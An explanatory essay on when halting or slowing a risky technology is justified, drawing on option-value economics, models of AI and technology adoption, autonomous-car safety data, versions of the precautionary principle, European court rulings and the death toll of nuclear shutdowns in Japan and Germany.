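In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why people who expect to learn more should hesitate before doing something irreversible. Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 12 but would flood a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth 20 or nothing, so its average value is 10, which favors building. If a survey next year will reveal the valley's true value, the government can wait and build only if the valley is worth nothing. If the delay reduces the dam's benefits by 1, waiting gives an average of 15.5 (half of 20 plus half of 11), compared with 12 for building now. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the dam's benefits by less than 8.

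The gain comes entirely from the survey. If nobody carries it out, the government knows no more after a year than it did before, and has only delayed the dam. The same is true of a halt during which nobody studies the danger.

Expecting to learn more does not always justify more caution now. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) considered a product that people can use in any amount, and whose heavier use today may cause more damage later. Better information will arrive before people decide how much to use in future. If they will be able to cut back if the news is bad, they have less to fear from using the product today, and this can outweigh the reasons for caution.

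Whether it does depends on how people feel about risk. Let u be the value they get from consumption. Economists measure risk aversion as A = −u″/u′, and "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, as P = −u‴/u″. For a wide class of standard functions, the prospect of better information justifies less use now only if

P > 2A

In the most common of these functions, the value of an extra pound falls by γ per cent when a person becomes 1 per cent richer. Then A is γ divided by consumption and P is (γ + 1) divided by consumption, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Many economists think γ is higher, which would make the prospect of learning a reason to use more of the product today. If people could not cut back later, Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument would favour using less today. Expecting to know more soon is therefore not enough to justify a halt. The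 case for one also depends on whether people could respond to what they learn.

Both sides of an argument about a halt can point to irreversible harm, since some catastrophes can't be repaired and patients who die during a delay can't be brought back. But the argument from the dam is about losing the ability to choose, not about how bad a loss is. After a year's halt, a government can still release the technology to the people who are still alive, whereas a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no one to change course. The deaths during a delay already count among the harms of halting, and calling them irreversible is no reason to count them twice. Still, keeping the option to release a drug next year doesn't help a patient with six months to live.

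A halt can also take away choices. If investors pull out, as wolajacy fears would happen with AI, a government may be unable to restart what it stopped. Releasing a technology can be hard to undo too, even without a catastrophe. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) write in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that language models might be impossible to remove from secondary schools even after it became clear that they harmed students' learning.

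### If people learn by waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger as time passes, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

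A sector should switch when

gain this year > chance that the disaster arrives this year × chance that the sector cannot switch back × loss from being stuck

In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it arrives after 20 years on average. If it comes, half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to give it up, and the damage in each would be one to five times the value of its output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the formula implies that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years. About 3 per cent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29 per cent after 30, and all of them after about 40.

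If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement should slow adoption for two reasons. First, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, as it might if better language models also produced better disinformation. Second, faster growth puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. Larger benefits raise the halting threshold if the size of the catastrophe is fixed, but they can justify a longer wait if the catastrophe grows with them.

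In the example, hardly anyone is harmed by waiting in the early years, because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Delaying a medicine that could save lives from the first day would do more harm. The result also depends on how fast the old technology improves. The faster it improves, the longer people should wait for the new one, so bad prospects without the new technology are a reason to adopt it sooner.

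Acemoglu and Lensman name several other changes that could reverse their results. If the damage is smaller than the value of what a sector produces with the technology, faster growth should speed up adoption. Faster adoption can also be right if regulation can prevent misuse, or if people need to use the technology to learn about its dangers.

In the model, companies also adopt the technology too soon when they bear only part of the damage. A government could let them adopt it freely where it would do little harm, and hold it back elsewhere until the danger looks small enough. Some rule of this kind always does better in the model than no regulation.

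### If people learn by using the technology

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning without use "lab learning". He compares it with a case where people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use reveals it sooner. His model has two periods. The technology brings a benefit b in each period if everyone uses it, and does damage d if it is dangerous, where d is larger than b. Benefits and damage in the second period count a fraction δ as much as those in the first.

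Suppose that people can stop using the technology after the first period. If everyone uses it at once, they find out whether it is dangerous. The first period is worth b − pd on average, where p is the probability of danger. With probability 1 − p the technology proves safe, and people enjoy the benefit again. Releasing it is worthwhile if b − pd + δ(1 − p)b is above zero, which means

p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

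For the invented drug, with b = 10, d = 40 and δ = 0.9, the regulator should release the drug if the probability of danger is below 39 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be 25 per cent. So a halt requires stronger evidence when people can learn only through use and can stop if they learn of harm.

If people cannot stop taking the drug, then on the same figures the regulator should release it to everyone only when the probability of danger is below about 15 per cent. Between 15 and 29 per cent it should release the drug to some patients, and above 29 per cent to none. (The printed formulas in Gans's manuscript of January 2024 contain algebra slips, so these limits are calculated from his payoffs.) An optimistic regulator should be more careful than if it could not learn more about the danger, because a mistake would be permanent. A regulator that puts the probability just above 25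 per cent, and would have kept the drug off the market if it could not learn more, should try it on a limited scale.

The conclusions differ when people can learn about a technology's dangers in the lab instead of by using it. If they can reverse the decision, Gans finds that the prospect of lab results should not change how much they use the technology now, because using it would teach them nothing extra. If they cannot reverse it, the prospect of lab results favours delay when the danger looks fairly unlikely. Anyone who opposes a halt because we learn from experience therefore needs to show that tests could not teach the same thing. Gans thinks that tests work well for drugs and buildings, but less well when the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but do damage once millions of people use it. Generative AI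 might make students less motivated at first but later give them better, personalised teaching.

His result also requires that people survive the first period in good enough shape to use what they have learnt. That assumption is reasonable for the harms he mainly discusses, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It fails for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the warning would arrive only with the catastrophe itself.

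### If people learn in both ways

Finding the danger of natalizumab took both more patients and more time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about in both ways, through wider use and as time passes. A company chooses how far to scale it up and cannot scale it back down. The company is more eager to expand than society would be, because it suffers less of any harm or takes more of the gains. It may also know things that the regulator does not, and the regulator cannot predict what the company will learn.

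Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. At each date, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up, and it adjusts the cap as new evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow 10,000 users in the first year, then 100,000 in the second if no harm appears, or keep the limit at 10,000 if there are worrying signs. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and may scale up as slowly as it likes.

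Letting the company expand more slowly than the cap allows is useful because the company is more eager to expand than society is. If even the company wants to hold back, it has probably learnt something that would make society hold back too. Its wish to expand faster than the cap allows is much weaker evidence of safety, since it would gain from expanding even when society would lose.

The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that is "time-consistent", at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This means the regulator will never later find that another policy would have done at least as well in every case and better in some. Time consistency matters for a temporary halt because a company that expects the government to abandon a restriction has less reason to adapt its plans to it.

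The proof fails if the company is more timid than society. A manufacturer that feared lawsuits might hold back a valuable medicine, and a cap would not speed its release. The case for a limit is also weaker if people can scale the technology back down, and a limit is useless if the regulator cannot measure or enforce it. The theorem also does not establish a safe speed. If the regulator thinks the danger likely enough, the cap is zero, which is a halt. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limits, and of who sets them, to democratic debate.

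Writing in June 2026, they say that the open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, seems premature in hindsight. Their reasons are that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that scaling them up had taught people a great deal about their benefits and dangers. This record is good evidence against dangers that would have shown up by then in systems of that kind, but much weaker evidence about dangers that only more capable systems would have.

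Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain in *Robust Technology Regulation* how a period without harm can mislead. When harm comes in rare, extreme events, such as a pandemic or a market crash, each period without one makes a developer a little more optimistic. The developer may stay just optimistic enough to continue when society, given the same evidence, would prefer to stop. They show that a tax on development may fail badly here, and that a hard limit protects against that failure.

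### Automated cars

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Kalra and Groves (2017), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked how many lives would be lost by waiting for nearly perfect automated cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, they compared releasing the cars when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were much safer.

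RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of the 500 scenarios modelled. In one, autonomous cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020. They are about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 per cent of all miles travelled. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, the law requires the cars to be almost perfect, and they do not go on sale until 2040. People then adopt them faster, and they reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them.

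Kalra and Groves assumed that automated cars improve by driving, so they would improve faster with more of them on the road. They also assumed that the cars were safer than human drivers from the day they went on sale, which makes it unsurprising that waiting leads to more deaths. A regulator in 2020 would not have known whether the cars were safer. The study is therefore better evidence about how safe a car should be before release than about how sure the regulator should be of its safety.

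A small improvement is also very hard to verify. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. A regulator would need more than 30 billion miles of driving, enough for about 400 deaths, to tell a car that causes 10 per cent fewer deaths from one that is no safer than human drivers. If the car caused 90 per cent fewer deaths, a few hundred million miles would be enough to show that it was safer. In Wald's terms, each mile is much stronger evidence when the difference is large. Kalra recognised the problem and asked how anyone could know that cars had reached a given level of safety before they were in wide use.

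She also warned that a single crash could cause a backlash that "could grind the industry to a halt", perhaps costing more lives than anything else. She thought automated vehicles should probably be released when they were between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was a co-founder and president of Nuro, which was developing such vehicles, and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the report.

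The forecast is now nine years old, and neither scenario came true. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and driverless taxis came into service in a few cities instead. Waymo, which runs one of these services, reported in a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles that its cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analysed the company's data up to mid-2025, covering nearly 100 million miles, and found 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). By March 2026 the total was more than 220 million miles, and Waymo (2026) put the reduction at 94 per cent.

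On Waymo's data page, the 94 per cent corresponds to 47 fewer serious crashes, or about three where human drivers would have had about 50. If the cars were only 10 per cent safer, there would be almost no chance of so few crashes. But these are Waymo's own figures and cover only its cars, which, according to Quartz (2026), drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The figures are also much weaker evidence about deaths, since only two or three would be expected from average American drivers over that distance.

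Within those limits, one company, Waymo, had a car by 2026 that was more than 90 per cent safer than human drivers on its measure of serious crashes. RAND's second scenario had such cars arriving in 2040. Much of the gap between 1.1 million and 580,000 lives comes from that 20-year delay, so waiting for a strict safety standard may cause far fewer deaths than the scenario suggests, though it would still cause some. At the end of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, and the company estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

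Waymo built this record by driving on public roads. In 2017 developers were running small fleets there with trained safety drivers behind the wheel, and Waymo has since increased its driverless mileage as its safety record has lengthened. This expansion is much closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit than to either of RAND's scenarios. A law that kept all self-driving cars off public roads until they were 90 per cent safer would have prevented the companies from collecting the evidence needed to lift it.

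## Precautionary principles and the risks of doing nothing

A law that keeps a technology off the market until its makers show that it is safe follows a precautionary principle. Such principles allow or oblige people to act against a danger before scientists have fully established that it exists. West Germany built its environmental policy on one in the mid-1970s, and by 2003 at least 14 international documents contained some version, according to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The versions differ in how much evidence they require, who must produce it, what has to happen once there is enough, and whether anyone has to count the harm that a precaution may do.

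### Three versions

At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments agreed on Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Under this principle, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. They may still delay if they judge a threat too unlikely to matter or a measure too expensive for what it achieves. The principle does not place the burden of proof on anyone.

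The Wingspread Statement of 1998 went further. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to human health or the environment, serious or not, and places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. Quotations of the statement, including Sunstein's, often stop there. The longer text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that decision-makers must examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". In assessments of dams or factories, "no action" usually means not building them, so this requirement is at least partly to consider the world without the technology. But the statement gives no rule for weighing the alternatives against each other.

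The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the most detailed of the three. It set out how the Commission meant to use the principle in the European Union. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. The principle applies only if the data are then too poor to determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials may respond with anything from a research programme or a public warning to a ban, or they may decide to do nothing.

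| Version | What triggers it | What follows | Who must produce evidence | Costs of acting and of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 | Threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Not specified | Only cost-effective measures count |
| Wingspread Statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | People should take precautions | The proponent | Examine all alternatives, but no rule for weighing them |
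| European Commission | Possible harm, scientifically evaluated but still uncertain | A proportionate response, open to review | The producer where a product needs prior approval; otherwise case by case | Compare both, in the short and long term |

The Commission's comparison is wider than an economic cost-benefit analysis, and a measure must reduce risk overall. The Commission also gives protecting health more weight than economic considerations. This helps when a ban would protect consumers at a manufacturer's expense, but not when people's health is at stake on both sides. The hypothetical drug from earlier may kill 40 people a year, but suspending it would lead to ten deaths a year among patients who do worse on the older drug. A regulator could not tell from the Commission's rule which deaths take precedence.

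Sunstein does not object to Rio Principle 15 and calls the Commission's approach generally quite sensible. He thinks such weak versions mainly correct people who demand certainty before they will spend anything. He writes that the main task for these versions is to match the evidence to the response. Weak evidence of harm might support only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. On a scale like this, a ban that would do more harm should require better evidence.

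### The paralysis argument

Sunstein's target is the strong principle, which he defines as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic cost is high. He adds only that the risk must have some minimum of scientific plausibility. Laid out in steps, his argument is:

1. Every option, including doing nothing, creates a risk to health, safety or the environment.
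2. The strong principle forbids any option that creates such a risk.
3. The strong principle therefore forbids every option.

He objects that the principle gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious. He thinks it can appear to give guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly because they dislike losses more than they value equal gains.

He supports the first step with many cases. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good ones from them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Substitutes for asbestos can cause cancer too. Ground-level ozone damages the lungs, but some evidence suggests that it also protects people from cataracts and skin cancer. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the fallout, and it is unclear whether this prevented more illness than it caused through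 anxiety, depression and suicide.

The evidence behind these examples varies a great deal. The head of the EPA worried that a strict limit on arsenic in American drinking water would make some local suppliers close, and that people would turn to private wells with even more arsenic in them. Nobody knew how many households would do so, or how bad their wells would be. That uncertainty does not matter under Sunstein's definition, because any plausible risk is enough. But the first step is true only because the bar is that low. If an option counts as risky only when there is good evidence that it would do serious harm, there will often be an option that passes.

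Sunstein's argument does not depend on the word "create", to which one might also object because a regulator who withholds a drug does not create the disease it would have treated. People adopt precautionary principles to protect health, and a patient's health is no better protected if the harm comes from a disease rather than a drug. Whether causing harm differs morally from failing to prevent it is a separate dispute.

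Sunstein did not invent the second step, although critics also complain that hardly anyone believes it. In the 1990s, a European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity. In 2002, the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that the principle forbids activities with uncertain but significant risks until science shows that the damage will not occur. Sunstein's argument succeeds against statements like these, and most defenders of precaution respond by proposing a different principle.

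### Who has to prove what

The legal scholar Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, rejects the second step. In his version, when a product or activity poses a serious threat, regulation is only a presumption that the proponent can overcome. The legislature decides what the proponent must prove, which might be that a product will not do substantial harm to health, that a factory uses the best safety equipment, or that an activity's benefits exceed its costs.

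According to Sachs, American law already works this way in many areas. Companies cannot sell a new drug or pesticide without approval, and nobody may practise medicine without a licence. Licensing reduces the risk from incompetent surgeons but also limits the number of doctors, and 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals. All 50 states still require a licence. Legislators can also write exceptions into a ban. When governments banned the insecticide DDT under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, they let countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

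These examples show that a strong principle need not lead to paralysis. But legislators license doctors because they think bad surgery would kill more people than a shortage of surgeons, a judgement they reached by weighing the two risks rather than by applying the principle. Sachs accepts that legislators should consider such trade-offs where they can, which in effect leaves them to solve Sunstein's problem.

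Sachs is less persuasive when he argues that drug approval has not held back medicine. He cites the American drug industry, which he says is the most innovative and profitable in the world and has developed antibiotics since the 1940s under a precautionary system. This answers critics who say that a burden of proof on the manufacturer would have prevented such drugs, but it does not show how many patients died waiting for them. Until 1962, as Sachs notes elsewhere in the article, an application to sell a new drug took effect unless the government objected. Makers of the early antibiotics therefore faced a much weaker burden than drug makers do today.

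Under Sachs's principle, harm that would continue without the technology can affect the evidence required only if the legislature says so. One example is the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, which bans the sale of a substance of "very high concern" after a set date. A manufacturer can win an exemption by showing, among other things, that the substance's social and economic benefits outweigh its risks. The greater those benefits, the less the manufacturer has to prove about safety. The benefits would make no difference if the law considered only whether the substance was harmful.

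Sachs also thinks that legislators need not give a speculative side effect of regulation the same weight as a documented danger. In 2008 Congress banned several phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic and can disrupt sexual development, from children's toys. Manufacturers might have replaced them with something worse, but Sachs sees no reason why that possibility should have stopped Congress. This is a sensible rule, and it can favour either side. When a new technology might cure a common disease, the deaths from the disease are often well documented, and the danger from the technology may be the speculative part. (Whether the technology would really cure the disease may be speculative too.)

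### Proportionality and consistency

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, treats the principle as a template with three blanks for how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what precaution to take. Filling in the blanks gives a particular version, such as "if there is credible evidence that a drug kills at least 20 people a year, suspend it".

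Steel then requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also rule it out. Efficiency means that if several precautions are consistent, people should prefer the least costly. Steel agrees with Sunstein that some versions of the principle forbid everything, and treats this as a reason to fill in the blanks differently.

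For the invented drug, the rule "suspend it if there is credible evidence that it kills anyone" is inconsistent, because suspension would itself lead to ten deaths a year, so the rule also rules out suspension. A version of the precautionary principle that counts only harms of 20 deaths or more does justify suspension, because the drug may kill 40. Now suppose the older drug could save only 300 of the 400 patients, so that suspension would lead to 100 deaths. Any version that counts 40 possible deaths must also count 100 well-established ones, so no consistent version would justify suspension.

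In Steel's account, the harm that a halt would prolong can rule out a halt that weak evidence would otherwise justify, and the better established that harm is, the stronger the evidence of danger has to be. But his test is much rougher than the halting threshold. If suspension would certainly lead to ten deaths, and the suspicion that the drug kills 40 people is credible but only 10 per cent likely to be right, the 20-death version still favours suspension, even though the expected number of deaths prevented is only four. Steel's approach is most useful when nobody can estimate how likely the danger is, and if somebody can, it is better to use that estimate.

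### Choosing the best worst case

Other philosophers have looked for a rule that needs no probabilities. The best known is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, this rule is far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 or 6 depending on the circumstances, and another 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

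Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions adapted from John Rawls: people cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the options they reject have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic rather than merely imaginable. Gardiner compares this to a family buying insurance, which gives up money it will hardly miss so that a fire cannot ruin it.

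The paralysis argument fails against this principle because the principle does not apply when every option might have an unacceptable outcome. If halting a technology and allowing it to continue could both lead to disaster, people have to decide in some other way.

Under Gardiner's principle, the harm that continues without a technology can determine whether a halt is justified, but it doesn't gradually raise the evidence required. Suppose that a new technology might cause a catastrophe and its only benefit would be better video games. People can do without the games, so a realistic threat is enough for a halt, and slightly better games would not change the evidence required. If the same technology would cure a disease that kills millions, people care a great deal about what they would lose, so the second condition fails and the principle no longer supports a halt. The principle doesn't settle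 the cases in between, where one has to decide how many lives are more than "relatively little". Maximin was also supposed to avoid judgments of probability, but people have to make some of them to decide whether a threat is realistic. The philosopher David Resnik tries to separate plausibility from probability. He considers a threat plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as a close precedent, even if it will almost certainly never happen.

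Some economists prefer minimax regret, which counts lost benefits. The regret from an option is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. In Hansson's example of the dying lake, treating the water is at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, and doing nothing is at most 7 points worse than treating it, so minimax regret favours treatment. Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst result of treatment (a dead lake and sick animals, at −17) is worse than a dead lake alone (−12). Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend minimax regret partly because it gives some weight to the benefits lost through precaution. A regulator who followed them would need no evidence about probabilities to take status-quo harm into account, because deaths from an unnecessary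 halt would already count as regret.

### Ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, set aside ordinary harms and reserve the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as the extinction of humanity or the collapse of life on Earth. Their case rests on what happens to small risks when people keep taking them. If a society accepts a probability p of ruin each year, its chance of surviving n years is

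(1 − p)ⁿ

With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the society has a 63 per cent chance of ruin within 1,000 years. Each year's gamble may look worthwhile on its own, but a society that always accepts such gambles will almost certainly be ruined eventually and lose everything it gained from the earlier ones.

Taleb and colleagues thereby deny the first step of the paralysis argument when the harm is ruin, since most options do not risk ruin. They also refuse to trade a risk of ruin against ordinary benefits. On their view, if a technology might end humanity, even millions of deaths from a disease it could cure would not raise the evidence needed to stop it, and the burden of proof would stay with the people who want to go ahead.

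This argument has two difficulties. First, it is about repeated risks. It gives a strong reason to reject a policy of accepting every small risk of ruin, but a weaker reason to refuse a risk that people would run only once.

Secondly, the world without the technology may also contain a risk of ruin, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Suppose this background risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that a new technology would halve it but carries a one-time 2 per cent risk of ruin when people first use it. The chance of surviving n years is 0.999ⁿ without the technology and 0.98 × 0.9995ⁿ with it. People are more likely to survive periods of up to about 40 years without the technology, and longer periods with it. Someone who cares only about avoiding ruin should then want stronger evidence before rejecting the technology for good, although they might still delay it if research could reduce the 2 per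 cent risk. So harm under the status quo can raise the evidence required even here, but only if that harm is a risk of ruin.

The principle also needs a minimum standard of evidence, since people can imagine some path to ruin from nearly any major decision, including a decision to halt. Taleb and colleagues say that genetically modified crops threaten ruin. The US National Academies concluded in 2016 that there was no substantiated evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb and colleagues would answer, correctly, that a few decades without harm cannot rule out a rare disaster. But the same is true of many other technologies, so they also need positive reasons for thinking that these crops could cause a global disaster.

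### Precaution in the European courts

Judges have had to decide how much evidence is enough for a precaution, and whether officials must consider its drawbacks. In 1996 the European Commission banned exports of British beef because of BSE, or mad cow disease. The European Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, ruling that when it is uncertain whether a health risk exists or how large it is, authorities may act before the danger is fully apparent.

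*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) set a minimum for the evidence that EU authorities need before they restrict a product as a precaution. Farmers were feeding small doses of an antibiotic, virginiamycin, to healthy animals to make them grow faster. EU governments withdrew its authorisation in 1998 because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk, and Pfizer, which made it, sued. The Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer but held that authorities cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically. They do not have to prove that the risk is real, but the scientific data available at the time must adequately support it. They may depart from their own committee's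 opinion if their reasons are of comparable scientific quality.

The court took into account that farmers did not strictly need the antibiotic and had other ways to raise animals. Little harm would therefore continue under the ban, apart from the cost to farmers and Pfizer. The judgment shows that limited evidence can justify a halt that does little harm. It leaves open whether the same evidence would have been enough to withdraw a medicine that patients depended on.

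The consequences of acting decided part of a later dispute. In 2013 the Commission restricted four insecticides because of the danger to bees: three neonicotinoids, made by Bayer and Syngenta, and fipronil, made by BASF. The General Court of the European Union, successor to the court that heard Pfizer's case, upheld the limits on the neonicotinoids but annulled most of those on fipronil because the Commission had imposed them without first assessing their impact, according to the court's press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018). The judges wrote, in a passage quoted in New Food's *Bayer assessing legal options after EU court upholds neonicotinoid restrictions*, that the Commission had not assessed the consequences of acting "as against the possible consequences of its inaction" and had therefore "breached the precautionary principle".

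Critics such as Sunstein usually complain that the principle leaves out the downsides of precaution, but here a court held that the principle requires the authorities to consider them. The court was enforcing a duty that the Commission had accepted in its own guidelines 18 years earlier.

The duty is modest. The court did not find that the restrictions would do more harm than good, or that the Commission needed better evidence about fipronil's effect on bees. Bayer and Syngenta also complained about the lack of an impact assessment, but their complaint failed. Courts give the Commission wide discretion in such matters and step in only for a manifest error or an abuse of its powers. Even if an assessment recorded large costs, the Commission could still decide that the bees mattered more. Under EU law, then, decision-makers must consider the harm that a halt would do, but judges do not raise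 the required evidence by any fixed amount because of it. Part of the fipronil ban survived for an unrelated reason. According to Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions*, the prohibition on selling treated seeds stayed in force because BASF did not sell such seeds and so was not directly concerned.

A duty to study the costs of a halt can go too far. In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a known carcinogen, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck the ban down in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to find the least burdensome way of dealing with an unreasonable risk. The court held that the agency therefore had to analyse the costs and benefits of a series of milder measures as well as those of the ban. Sunstein cites the case because the court pointed out that some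 substitutes for asbestos also cause cancer. Sachs cites it because, as of 2011, the EPA had not used the same power to restrict any existing chemical since the ruling. Both are right, because the risk from substitutes was real, but the agency could not meet the demand for analysis and asbestos stayed on sale. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that companies still imported.

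World trade law has a different safeguard. A country may restrict imports of food, plants or animals on incomplete evidence, but only provisionally, and it must look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. This fits the earlier finding that a halt is worth much less if nobody uses it to study the danger. The European Commission applies a similar rule to its own precautions, but how long they last depends on scientific progress rather than a date, so a restriction may last for decades if the science does not advance.

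### Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan and Germany then halted many reactors that the tsunami had not touched. Economists have tried to estimate how many deaths these halts caused.

Japan's remaining reactors shut down one after another for routine inspections, and the authorities let hardly any restart. None was running from September 2013 to August 2015. In effect, the burden of proof had moved to the power companies. They burned more imported fuel instead, and the price of electricity rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions.

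In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of ending nuclear power production in Japan after the Fukushima accident. Electricity prices rose by different amounts across the country because some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others. The economists compared deaths in 21 large cities as prices changed, taking account of the temperature. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in these cities, which held 28 per cent of Japan's population. The same rate across the country would mean about 4,600. The study cites 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima, and concludes that ending nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident itself.

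That comparison does not show that the halt was a mistake, because closing reactors in 2012 could not save anyone who had died because of the accident in 2011. The relevant figure is the number of people who would have died in future accidents if the reactors had kept running, which the study does not estimate. The accident was also evidence that Japan's safety rules had missed a serious hazard, which made a temporary halt for inspections much easier to justify than it would have been a year earlier.

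The effect of prices is also hard to isolate, because the government was urging people to save electricity at the same time. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that these campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. Their result supports the idea that a shortage of electricity can kill, but it makes it less certain how many deaths came from prices alone. However, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi did not count deaths from the pollution caused by the extra fossil fuel, so the halt may have caused more deaths than they estimated. The government could have prevented some of the harm by subsidising heating for poorer and older people. A halt with such help needs less evidence to justify it, because it does less harm.

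Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and a ninth in 2015. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) used hourly data and a machine-learning model to predict how much power the country's other plants would produce with and without those closures. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, and that the total cost to society was about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly because of deaths from pollution.

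Germany could have burned less coal if it had kept its reactors open and built the same wind and solar farms. One criticism of the estimate is that renewable energy, not coal, replaced the lost nuclear power. Germany's annual nuclear output fell by about 64 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2017, while its annual renewable output rose by about 111. These figures measure the change since 2010, not the effect of the closures. The criticism is stronger if the closures made Germany build renewables faster, because the model assumes renewables would have grown just as much without the closures. In that case, Germany would have burned some of the coal anyway, and the estimate is too high.

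The number of deaths attributed to Germany's nuclear halt also depends on the baseline. In the early 2000s, Germany decided to give up nuclear power by about 2022. In late 2010 the government extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average, then reversed itself after Fukushima. The halt took away many years of nuclear power compared with the extension, but compared with the older plan it closed many of the reactors at most a few years earlier, so the total number of deaths is much smaller. Nobody can identify the individual victims, so the yearly figure comes from studies of how pollution affects death rates, and its accuracy depends on whether those studies apply to Germany.

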